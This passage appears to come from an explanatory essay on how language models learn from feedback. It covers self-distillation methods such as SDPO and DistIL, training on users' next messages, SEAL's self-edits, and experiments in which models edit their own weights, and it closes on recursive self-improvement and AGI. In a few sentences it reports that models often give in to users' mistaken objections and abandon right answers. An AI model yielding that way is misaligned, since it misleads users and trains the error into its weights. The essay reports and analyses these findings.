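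Song and colleagues then trained the model to produce the revised answer from the original question alone, giving more weight to revisions that beat the average first attempt. First-attempt accuracy on the logic puzzles rose to 80.2%. In the multiplication example, the model writes 108 after the objection, and the update raises the probability of 108 given only "27 × 4". The model's own revision is the training target, so the objection doesn't have to contain one.

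A second method trained the model to predict the criticism, and it reached 88.0%. The gains were much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, where the two methods scored 54.8% and 56.7%, compared with 52.6% for training without criticism. Results got worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence that only stated whether the answer was correct. This is expected, because models often can't fix an error when told only that there is one.

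### The model as its own teacher

Training on a revised answer requires having that answer first, and it treats all of the answer's tokens alike. Self-distillation can avoid both problems. Distillation normally means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra text in its context. Snell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2022, and other researchers soon used it to make a model behave as if a long instruction were always in its context.

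Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, applied it to feedback. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. The model answers a question *x*. In this role it is the student, and its answer is *y*.
2. Something outside the model produces feedback *f*, such as an error message from a program.
3. The software adds *f* to the context and runs the same model over the answer it has already written. In this role the model is the teacher. It doesn't write a new answer and only assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the old one and to their alternatives.
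4. A gradient update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss adds up the difference between the two at every position *t* in the answer:

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before position *t*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities *p* is from another list *q*. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the lists are identical. The software treats the teacher's probabilities as constants because otherwise the update could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

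Suppose feedback on 27 × 4 lowers the probability of 98 from 0.60 to 0.05 and raises that of 108 from 0.30 to 0.90. The logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's measures how much the feedback raises or lowers the probability of each answer. The last column shows one update with a step size of 0.1 in a toy model with a separate score for each row.

| Answer | Student | Teacher | Log ratio | Student after one update |
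|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.57 |
| 108 | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 | 0.33 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.10 |

This solves problems that a plain reward does not. Although the student wrote 98, training still makes 108 more likely, because the loss compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position, not just the one in the answer. Each position also gets its own log ratios, so the feedback can penalize the faulty step without penalizing a correct one such as 20 × 4 = 80.

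The result depends on how the model reacts to the feedback in its context. If the objection doesn't move it towards 108, the student has no correction to learn from the teacher. If the student had correctly answered 108 and the model gave in to a user's mistaken objection, the same update would make the student less likely to give the right answer.

### What SDPO achieved

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems to compare SDPO with an improved version of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all of the model's attempts fail. SDPO's feedback consisted of error messages, failed unit tests and, if another of the model's attempts had succeeded, that attempt. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the programming problems and the average score on four tests of other abilities.

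| Training | Programming | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts, and the model forgot slightly less. The researchers seem to have held back some of the unit tests rather than whole problems. If so, the scores measure how well the model learned these problems, not how well it would do on new ones. For science and tool use, they kept separate test questions, and the only feedback in training was a successful attempt at the same question. Average accuracy over two models was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO, and SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. With GRPO, the model learned to fill its reasoning with "Wait" and "Hmm", and in one answer it repeated the same calculation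 four times.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because such a small model can't make good use of an error message. The trend is encouraging for larger models, but Hübotter and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters in these comparisons.

Training also works better when the teacher doesn't immediately pick up the student's mistakes. When the teacher used the student's newest weights at every step, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never got above 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two kinds of teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's.

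### Learning from the user's next message

A programming problem comes with tests, but in most conversations the only feedback is what the user writes next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the user's next message as *f*. They selected 14,000 real conversations with older ChatGPT models, in which users had often complained or asked for changes, and split them into about 50,000 exchanges, each with a request, an answer and the user's next message. The teacher was given the next message in advance. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before training, after training on these conversations, and after training on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

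| Test | Before | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they came without any labels or rewards. Plain fine-tuning on the old assistants' answers cut the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9, because it taught the model to copy answers that users had often disliked.

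Most messages in a conversation aren't corrections. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks, "What is 27*4?" The second question has no bearing on the email, so the teacher and the student give the email's tokens nearly the same probabilities. The log ratios are therefore close to zero, and the update changes almost nothing. This means the method doesn't need a separate filter to identify feedback.

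Some of the ratios for unrelated messages were slightly positive rather than zero, though, as if a change of subject were mild approval. A user who doesn't notice that 98 is wrong and moves on could therefore make 98 a little more likely.

These experiments also used a form of the update that takes less compute because it uses only the tokens in the recorded answer. If the answer was 98, its log ratio of −2.48 makes 98 less likely, but the +1.10 for 108 is ignored. The right answer then gains only its share of the probability that 98 loses, as it does after a penalty. Over many fresh attempts by the model itself, this averages out to the full update, but that isn't guaranteed with old recordings of another model's answers.

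The method worked fastest on style. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a language model play a user who liked short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In another run, the model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones.

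Learning facts this way is riskier than learning style, because users can choose the style they want but not the value of 27 × 4. Many models still abandon right answers under pressure, and training a model on its own reactions to users would build that weakness into its weights. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish sincere feedback from manipulation, and suggest giving the teacher, in its context, principles for interpreting what users write.

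### What the teacher should see

The teacher is the student given extra text, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique following the student's own steps worked better than a complete correct solution.

Suppose the student works out 27 × 4 by writing 20 × 4 = 80, then 7 × 4 = 18, then 98. The model solution instead starts with 25 × 4 = 100, then adds two more fours to get 108. With that solution in its context, the teacher gives a high probability to starting with 25 and a low probability to the student's "20", so the update makes a correct step less likely. A critique avoids this if it repeats 20 × 4 = 80 word for word and then continues with 7 × 4 = 28. The teacher then gives a high probability to the student's steps up to the error and a very low probability to the 18.

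Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 maths problems. A larger model that was given the correct solutions wrote the critiques. On 30 test problems with 12 answers each, the trained model was right 35.8% of the time with step-by-step critiques, 30.6% with complete solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. These scores are weak evidence, because the difference between critiques and solutions is 19 answers out of 360, and the researchers chose the best point in each training run using the same 30 problems. The plots of log ratios are more convincing, because with a complete solution in the context, even a fully correct answer received negative values almost throughout.

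Repeating too much of the student's text can also reduce accuracy. When Hübotter and colleagues put the student's whole failed attempt into the teacher's context along with the error message and a successful attempt, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. The teacher had become too likely to repeat the attempt, including its mistakes. The critiques in the maths experiment avoid this by copying only the part before the error.

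Error messages have a different weakness, which is that they often show that something failed but not why. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found that SDPO depends heavily on having a successful attempt to show the teacher, and gets much weaker when the model makes only one attempt per problem. They added to the teacher's context an explanation of the failure, which the model wrote after seeing the feedback, and a "playbook" of lessons from earlier problems. The software removed playbook entries that had misled the model at least as often as they had helped.

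On a task that required writing programs in a small, unfamiliar language, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a version of SDPO solved 0.6% of the test problems. When training also used the explanations and the playbook, the model solved 35.8%. The playbook resembles Spark's notebook, but the agent doesn't need it after training because the updates have moved some of its content into the weights.

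### A better teacher can make the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) proved in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that using SDPO's loss to move a student towards a better teacher isn't guaranteed to improve the student.

The 27 × 4 example shows a small case of this problem. The teacher gives all other answers a combined probability of 0.05 and the student gives them 0.10, so training should lower the student's figure. The first update instead raises it from 0.100 to 0.103, a change hidden by rounding to two decimal places. The loss reduces the probability of 98 so sharply that some of it moves to the other answers, even though the student already gives them more probability than the teacher does.

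It hardly matters there, because 108 gains far more. But a student can lose more than it gains. In an invented example, three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and an idealised update multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher/student)^0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
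| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Average reward | | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0.28 |

The teacher earns more on average than the student, but the student earns less after moving towards it. The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, and most of the probability the student takes away from that answer goes to the bad one. If the student kept moving towards this same teacher, it would eventually match the teacher and earn 0.405. In real training, the teacher changes and the run ends, so the loss may last.

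A second proof concerns credit for early decisions. SDPO compares student and teacher at each token, taking the text before it as given. If a harmless-looking first step leads to trouble later, the comparison penalizes the later tokens but not the first step. Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the student ends with an average reward of 1/3 under this shortcut and 2/5 under the full calculation.

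Their alternative, DistIL, uses a different measure of distance, the cross-entropy −Σ q log p, where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* the student's. With the idealised update used in the proofs, every probability moves straight towards the teacher's, so in the multiplication example the probability of 108 would rise and all the others would fall. When scoring a token, DistIL also counts the disagreements that follow it. With this addition, they prove that an update towards a better teacher always helps under idealised conditions.

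In practice, DistIL scored modestly higher than SDPO. After five hours of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO. On programming problems, it scored 48.2% with DistIL, 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO. SDPO was less stable in long runs, and by one measure its biology score collapsed after about 100 steps. The proofs show that SDPO can fail, but these runs suggest that it usually doesn't fail badly.

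### Learning the new without losing the old

For a correction to last, the model has to learn it and keep its other abilities. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, September 2026) measured both in 1,200 training runs. It calls the gain on the new task "acquisition" and the change on five general tests "retention". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, a small Mistral model, and varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, how quickly the teacher followed the student, and the direction of the KL divergence.

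Two of the five tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One wrote every number in base nine, where 27 × 4 is 121, and the other rotated the directions on a map by 90 degrees. These two tasks are the closest to correcting a stubborn error, because the model starts out confident in the wrong answer.

SDPO trains on the student's own text, which could be a handicap when the error is a deep habit. A student with a strong habit of using base ten keeps writing base-ten solutions, so the teacher never demonstrates the new rule from the start. On the contradictory tasks, the models learned more when the teacher wrote the text, by a median of 8 percentage points, and retention hardly changed. On the ordinary tasks, it made little difference who wrote it.

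The speed at which the teacher followed the student mattered on every task. Faster following helped up to a point, which differed between tasks and models, and then did harm. At the fastest setting shown for Qwen, accuracy on all five tasks ended at or below its level before training. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether a moving teacher is better than a frozen one, and Zuin and colleagues suggest that this was because the studies had tried different speeds. The direction of the divergence mattered least overall.

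Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions still taught most tasks best, but where it led, it lost 3 to 21 points of retention. For the same amount of learning, most versions of self-distillation preserved more of the model's other abilities. A developer who needs a rule to stick, whatever else the model loses, might still choose fine-tuning. But losing several points each time is too much for someone who wants to keep correcting the same model for years.

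General accuracy tests may also fail to detect some of the damage. A teacher that has seen the answer can respond without expressing uncertainty, and a student trained to match it may learn the confident tone without the knowledge behind it. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) cites a study in which self-distillation suppressed a model's expressions of uncertainty. The model did better on the kind of problem it had trained on and worse on others.

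### Consolidating memories in sleep

All these methods update a network that wasn't built for it. Google researchers have proposed changing the network as well. When an ordinary language model is in use, its context changes with every token and its weights don't change at all. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design by the same researchers that adds intermediate rates of change. That design has a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which updates its weights on its own schedule. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million.

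In such a network, the correction to 27 × 4 would first reach a fast block, where later updates could overwrite it. The model therefore has periods of "sleep", in which it receives little or no new input and works on what it already has, in two stages.

The first is memory consolidation. The software switches on unused parameters in a slower block and switches off some in a faster one. It then trains the new parameters by distillation to reproduce what the faster block had learned. The parameters that were already active in the slower block don't change, which protects old knowledge. Distillation usually trains a small model to match a large one, but here it trains the larger network to match the smaller version without the new parameters. Behrouz and colleagues call this knowledge seeding.

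In the second stage, "dreaming", the model helps design its own training by generating practice material. It uses reinforcement learning to rehearse what it has recently learned and connect it with what it already knew. After a correction to 27 × 4, it might practise related multiplications.

Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped on tests of learning new facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and learning tasks in sequence. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of October 27, 2026, presents sleep as a way to keep adding facts while limiting forgetting. Every round of consolidation uses up spare parameters, so the network has to grow or keep some in reserve. Consolidation also copies whatever the fast block has learned, so if a user's correction was mistaken, sleep would make the mistake permanent too.

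### Text or weights

A few of these experiments also compared training the model with only giving it text, and which worked better depended on what the model had to learn. For a simple preference, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the untrained model, given a full description of the simulated user's taste, did about as well as the model trained on the user's messages, though training sometimes worked better.

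Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, which uses criticism to improve a text without changing the model's weights. It raised the story-writing score from 4.2 to 8.3 out of 10, close to the 8.8 that their self-distillation reached. On logic puzzles about liars, however, accuracy went from 5.8% to 5.5%, while self-distillation reached 80.2%. Written advice can describe a good story, but it apparently can't give an 8-billion-parameter model the ability to solve these puzzles.

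The most direct comparison comes from Hübotter and colleagues, who had Qwen3-8B attempt each of nine programming problems up to 2,750 times. They chose problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. In one condition, the model started from scratch on each attempt. In another, feedback from earlier attempts stayed in its context, with the oldest dropped when the context was full. In the third, SDPO used the feedback to update the weights after every 16 attempts.

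The model found a solution in 41.5% of cases when it started afresh, 35.6% when it kept the feedback in its context and 53.2% when it trained on the feedback. On average, the context was full after about 1,000 attempts and older feedback began to drop out. The researchers suggest this may be why keeping the feedback helped so little in long runs. The model solved one problem only with SDPO, on the 321st attempt.

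GRPO would not have helped before the first success. SDPO could learn from the failures, even though its teacher could hardly solve the problems either. On 78% of the questions in the wider set, the model never produced a correct program after a single round of feedback. The teacher still identified which tokens to change well enough to lead the student to a solution over many small updates.

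## Can a model improve its own weights?

SDPO and the other self-distillation methods start from feedback the model didn't produce, such as an error message or a user's reply. A developer could instead have the model grade its own answers to 27 × 4 and train it on the ones it marks correct. That can help only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them.

### Checking has to beat answering

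Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into something they could measure. In their procedure, a model answers each question many times, the same model judges the answers, and the software keeps those it approves of for fine-tuning. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that the judging alone achieves:

gap = accuracy of the approved answers − accuracy of all answers

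Suppose again that the model answers 98 in 60% of attempts, 108 in 30% and something else in the rest. The table shows three imaginary judges.

| Approves 108 | Approves wrong answers | Approved answers that are right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 30% of the time | 56% | +26 |
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 30% | 0 |
| 60% of the time | 90% of the time | 22% | −8 |

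The second judge approves nearly every right answer, but it is useless because it approves wrong answers just as often. Training on the third judge's choices would make the model worse.

The model's answers must also vary, since there is nothing to select if they are all the same, and the fine-tuned model must reproduce the approved answers faithfully. The model's accuracy then rises by at least the gap minus whatever the fine-tuning loses.

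Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models, all from 2024 or earlier. On factual questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 size they list, even though the largest version answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the solutions it approved were right. The smaller versions gained nothing, although checking a finished sudoku mostly means looking for repeated digits. Newer small models seem able to check their solutions, judging by the SAT puzzles of Stav and colleagues, where Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its wrong answers.

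Repeating the procedure soon stopped helping. On school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for a 72-billion-parameter model as for one with 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also became less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that it couldn't recognise right answers it rarely gave, so training removed them. DeepSeek later kept its proof verifier useful for longer by running many checks on every proof, but that verifier had learned from human grades.

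### Making likely answers likelier

Training a model on its own output can improve it, even though the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't create new information by processing its own output. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains as "sharpening", in which training makes the model more likely to give the answers it already rates highly.

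A model writes one token at a time, so its answer may not be the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model starts with a guess 60% of the time and then continues in ten equally likely ways, so each complete guess has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it starts a proper calculation, which it finishes in the same way nine times out of ten, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Always picking the most likely next token leads to a guess, although the calculation is six times as likely as any single guess. Finding the most likely complete answer can take an impractically long search, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy, so the model's own probabilities can be used to judge its answers.

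Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from a model, kept the most probable one, and fine-tuned the model on the kept answers. This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on competition maths, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school maths, compared with always picking the most likely next token. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

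They also proved a limit. Let p be the probability that the original model gives to its highest-rated answer. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of 1/p, which they call the coverage coefficient. If p is 0.3, the answer turns up about once in three attempts, and if p is one in a million, about once in a million. (In some simplified models, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers avoids this cost.)

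The answer with the highest probability can also be wrong. In the reinforcement learning version of sharpening, the ideal update raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring the probabilities for 27 × 4 gives this:

| Answer | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 108 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
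| All others, counted as one | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

If 108 had started at 60% and 98 at 30%, the same two rounds would have brought 108 to 94%. Sharpening removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next and reinforces those the model makes consistently. Using a majority vote as the judge has the same effect. In the original example, sharpening also makes the error harder to correct later through rewards, because the model produces 108 less often.

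A model can also assign higher probability to the wrong kind of answer. Short answers tend to be more probable than long ones, so on school maths an older GPT-3.5 model assigned higher probability to answers that skipped the reasoning.

### A model that writes its own lessons

If the judgement comes from outside the model, the model can still choose what to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called SEAL that does this in two nested loops.

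In SEAL's inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. Gradient descent trains a copy of the model on these statements, and the copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, a grader compares these answers with the known ones. The model tries several self-edits for each passage and is then trained to write more like the one that helped most. It might learn, for example, to write that 108 ÷ 4 is 27 and 54 × 4 is 216 when given a note that 27 × 4 is 108. Lampinen and colleagues had already trained a model on conclusions it wrote itself. SEAL also learns which kinds of text improve the answers, though gradient descent still determines how each weight changes.

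This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0% on questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Training on the model's own text also worked better than training on text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

In a second experiment, the self-edit specified training settings instead of facts. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters saw a few examples of a visual puzzle from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It chose how to produce more examples from them, for instance by rotating or reflecting the grids, and how long and how fast to train. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles without a change to its weights, and settings chosen by people still did better than its own. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the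 model could solve with the best settings.

SEAL's updates also interfere with each other. According to MIT News, the model slowly gets worse at earlier tasks as it keeps adapting, and the researchers left fixing this to future work.

SEAL's model fills in a template that people wrote, such as "produce a list of implications". In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B also write the template and choose the training settings. Its accuracy peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human template, which asked for several rewrites of the passage. The model's templates soon became very similar. Showing the model its best and worst earlier templates helped for a while but could also make them converge faster.

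### Editing weights without gradients

In November 2026, two papers described models that write changes to their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B access to its weights through a Python session with gradients switched off. The model received its graded answers to 256 maths problems. It could run code up to 200 times and had 20 test runs, in which it could answer practice problems with and without an edit or inspect its hidden states. The edits affected only these test runs, so the model doing the reasoning stayed the same throughout.

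In one early session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, while nearly all the finished ones were right. The model looked for whatever kept it from finishing and settled on a rank-one edit:

1. It averaged the hidden states at layer 8 over 20 answers that had finished, and did the same for 20 that had run out of tokens.
2. It subtracted the first average from the second and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction u that separates unfinished answers from finished ones.
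3. It took the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output and replaced each matrix W with W − 0.05 u(uᵀW).
4. It answered the same practice problems with the old and the new weights, and kept the edit because the new weights did better in all three tests.

A two-dimensional example shows what the third step does. Suppose the averages are (1, 2) for finished answers and (4, 6) for unfinished ones. Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). If W turns some input into the output (2, 1), the part of that output along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing half of that part, instead of 5%, makes the effect easier to see. This subtracts 0.5 × 2 × u = (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.4, 0.2). The part along u has fallen from 2 to 1, and the part at right angles to u is unchanged. The edit is rank-one because every column of the change to W is a multiple of u. ROME's edits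 are also rank-one, but they target the key for one subject, while this one weakens a direction for every input.

Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The larger gains came from a second series of sessions, in which the model could compare up to four edits at once. Before it submitted an edit, the software tested it on 256 reserved problems and showed the model the result. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew. It had found no edit worth keeping in three of them, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the test on the reserved problems showed almost no gain. This is how the three submitted edits did on the 490 problems:

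| Session | Edit | Accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger bias in 7 layers | 57.8 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed and enlarged in the last layer | 61.3 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Slightly larger bias in 48 layers | 63.8 | +6.6 |

The edit in session 2 was also rank-one, but it subtracted five times the part along its direction, which reversed that part and made it four times as large. The simpler edit in session 8 added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer that uses linear attention, a form of attention that uses less compute and keeps a running summary of earlier text. According to the explanation the model generated, this makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

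Fan and colleagues started each of the eight sessions from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so no session built on an earlier gain. The sessions differed only in their random seed. The paper emphasises that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions, but three results in random order will be in ascending order one time in six. If session 8 had come first, the later edits would have made the model in use worse.

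### Where the 6.6 points came from

The best edit mainly helped the model finish. With the original weights, 33.6% of answers reached the limit of 16,384 tokens and so counted as wrong. With the edit, 26.1% did. The share of finished answers therefore rose from 66.4% to 73.9%, and the share of those that were right hardly changed:

before: 57.2 / 66.4 = 86.1%

after: 63.8 / 73.9 = 86.3%

If 86% of the additional 7.5 points of finished answers are right, that gives 6.5 points, which is almost the whole gain.

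Endless repetition explains only part of this gain. In the paper's most striking example, the original model repeats one sentence 549 times until it runs out of tokens, and the edited model answers correctly. But only 5.6% of the original model's answers met the paper's definition of a loop. Even if the edit had eliminated every loop and 86% of those answers had then been right, accuracy would have risen by only 4.8 points. The rest of the gain must have come from answers that were too long but didn't loop. The paper doesn't report how many loops remained after this edit, so the contribution from fixing loops could be much smaller than 4.8 points.

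Getting more right answers from the same number of tokens is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics. A higher token limit, which Fan and colleagues didn't test, might have achieved some of the same gain with the original weights.

### Repairing a damaged copy

In another experiment, the researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the original weights. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupted, and it had to find and repair them.

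The model compared the largest weight in each of the damaged copy's output matrices with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times the median in the others. The model then capped every weight at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others it had flagged as possibly damaged. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes reduced accuracy. On six sets of questions about images that the model had not used to make the repair, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

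The repair didn't recover the original weights. It replaced them with capped values unrelated to the originals, and the copy works because these values are too small to disrupt the rest of the model. The fault was also unusually easy to see. Noise with 60 times the spread of the weights had barely affected accuracy, so the researchers had to use damage extreme enough to stand out. A mistake about 27 × 4 wouldn't show up as a weight a thousand times too large.

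Smaller models from the same family still failed at this task. The 9-billion-parameter model even printed a statistic in which the damaged matrix stood out by a factor of eight, and didn't comment on it. When editing their own weights, the smaller models did no better:

- The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. Nine tenths of its code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
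- The 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing with any of the edits it tested, but kept adding more and withdrew them only at the end.
- The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The pattern is plausible, but each of the smaller models completed only one session per task, and the largest model also ended most of its sessions without an edit.

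### Five generations of edits

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a method in which each edit to a model's weights builds on the last. Zhang and Li tested it on Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the current model answers 500 new maths problems four times each. It then studies its graded answers and writes programs that edit its weights, producing one candidate edit in each of eight separate sessions. The software scores all eight candidates on a fixed set of 500 "gate" problems that the model can't read, and merges the best edit into the weights if it scores higher than the current model. The edited model then writes the next edits.

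The prompt suggests a rank-one edit like the one above, except that u is the difference between the average activations on wrong and right answers. The model could also use other tools, and Zhang and Li print only an illustrative program, so it isn't clear what the successful edits changed.

The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on the gate problems, and the fifth gained nothing. Picking the best of eight candidates makes such gains look larger than they are. If none of the eight edits had any real effect, and chance moved each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best would still appear to gain about 0.9 points on average.

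A separate test set of 500 problems, which played no part in choosing the edits, avoids this bias. Accuracy there rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error. Fan and colleagues, who used about as many problems and twice as many answers to each, had margins of 1.4 to 1.7 points either way, so a gain of 1.45 points could be mostly chance. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 82.6% to 84.8%. Sharpening alone would tend to lower that share over many attempts, but the rise is only 11 problems. SelfWrite also limited answers to 16,384 tokens and doesn't report how many reached that limit before and after the edits, so some of the gain may again have come from finishing more often.

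Both systems relied on an answer key to grade the answers the models studied and the tests used to choose which edits to keep. Neither system had to judge its own mathematics, so the limit on what a model can learn from its own output doesn't apply. Ordinary reinforcement learning could have used the same graded problems, but neither paper compares it with its own edits. Neither paper tried to correct a particular wrong answer, either. A direction averaged over dozens of different problems can capture a general habit, such as failing to stop, but a mistake about 27 × 4 would hardly affect the average.

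## Does general intelligence require a neural network that improves itself?

The models that edited their own weights in November 2026 gained a few points on maths tests. Many people who write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work of an educated person, expect far more from self-improvement. Some treat it as the main thing today's models lack. That view combines four claims about what a general intelligence must do, and the 27 × 4 example shows how they differ:

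- It must learn within a task. After the user's objection, the system answers 108 and goes on using 108 for the rest of the conversation.
- It must keep what it learns. The next morning, in a new conversation, it still answers 108.
- It must keep it in its weights. It answers 108 even after the user has deleted every saved note.
- It must direct its own improvement. Nobody objects to the 98. The system finds out by itself that it is unreliable at multiplication, decides what to practise and checks whether the practice worked.

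Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. An agent with a notebook, such as Spark, keeps what it learns, though its weights never change. Cursor's Tab model keeps what it learns in its weights, but engineers choose the reward and decide when to release a new version. So even if an AI employee would be useless without a memory, it doesn't follow that the memory has to be in the weights, or that the employee has to be in charge of updating them.

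"Self-improvement" is also a loose term. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, sort its meanings by what the system can change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. In the weakest sense, it means ordinary training, in which a model "updates its own weights given data". Every language model did this before its release, so requiring self-improvement in this sense is trivial. In the most ambitious sense, it means recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs ever more capable versions of itself. They call this "currently theoretical".

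### Where the idea comes from

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, predicted that a machine with real intelligence would probably do things best described as improving itself (quoted in *Self-improving AI*, Hall, 2007). This is one of the oldest statements on the subject and the closest to a requirement, but it describes what an intelligent machine would do once it existed, not what would make it intelligent.

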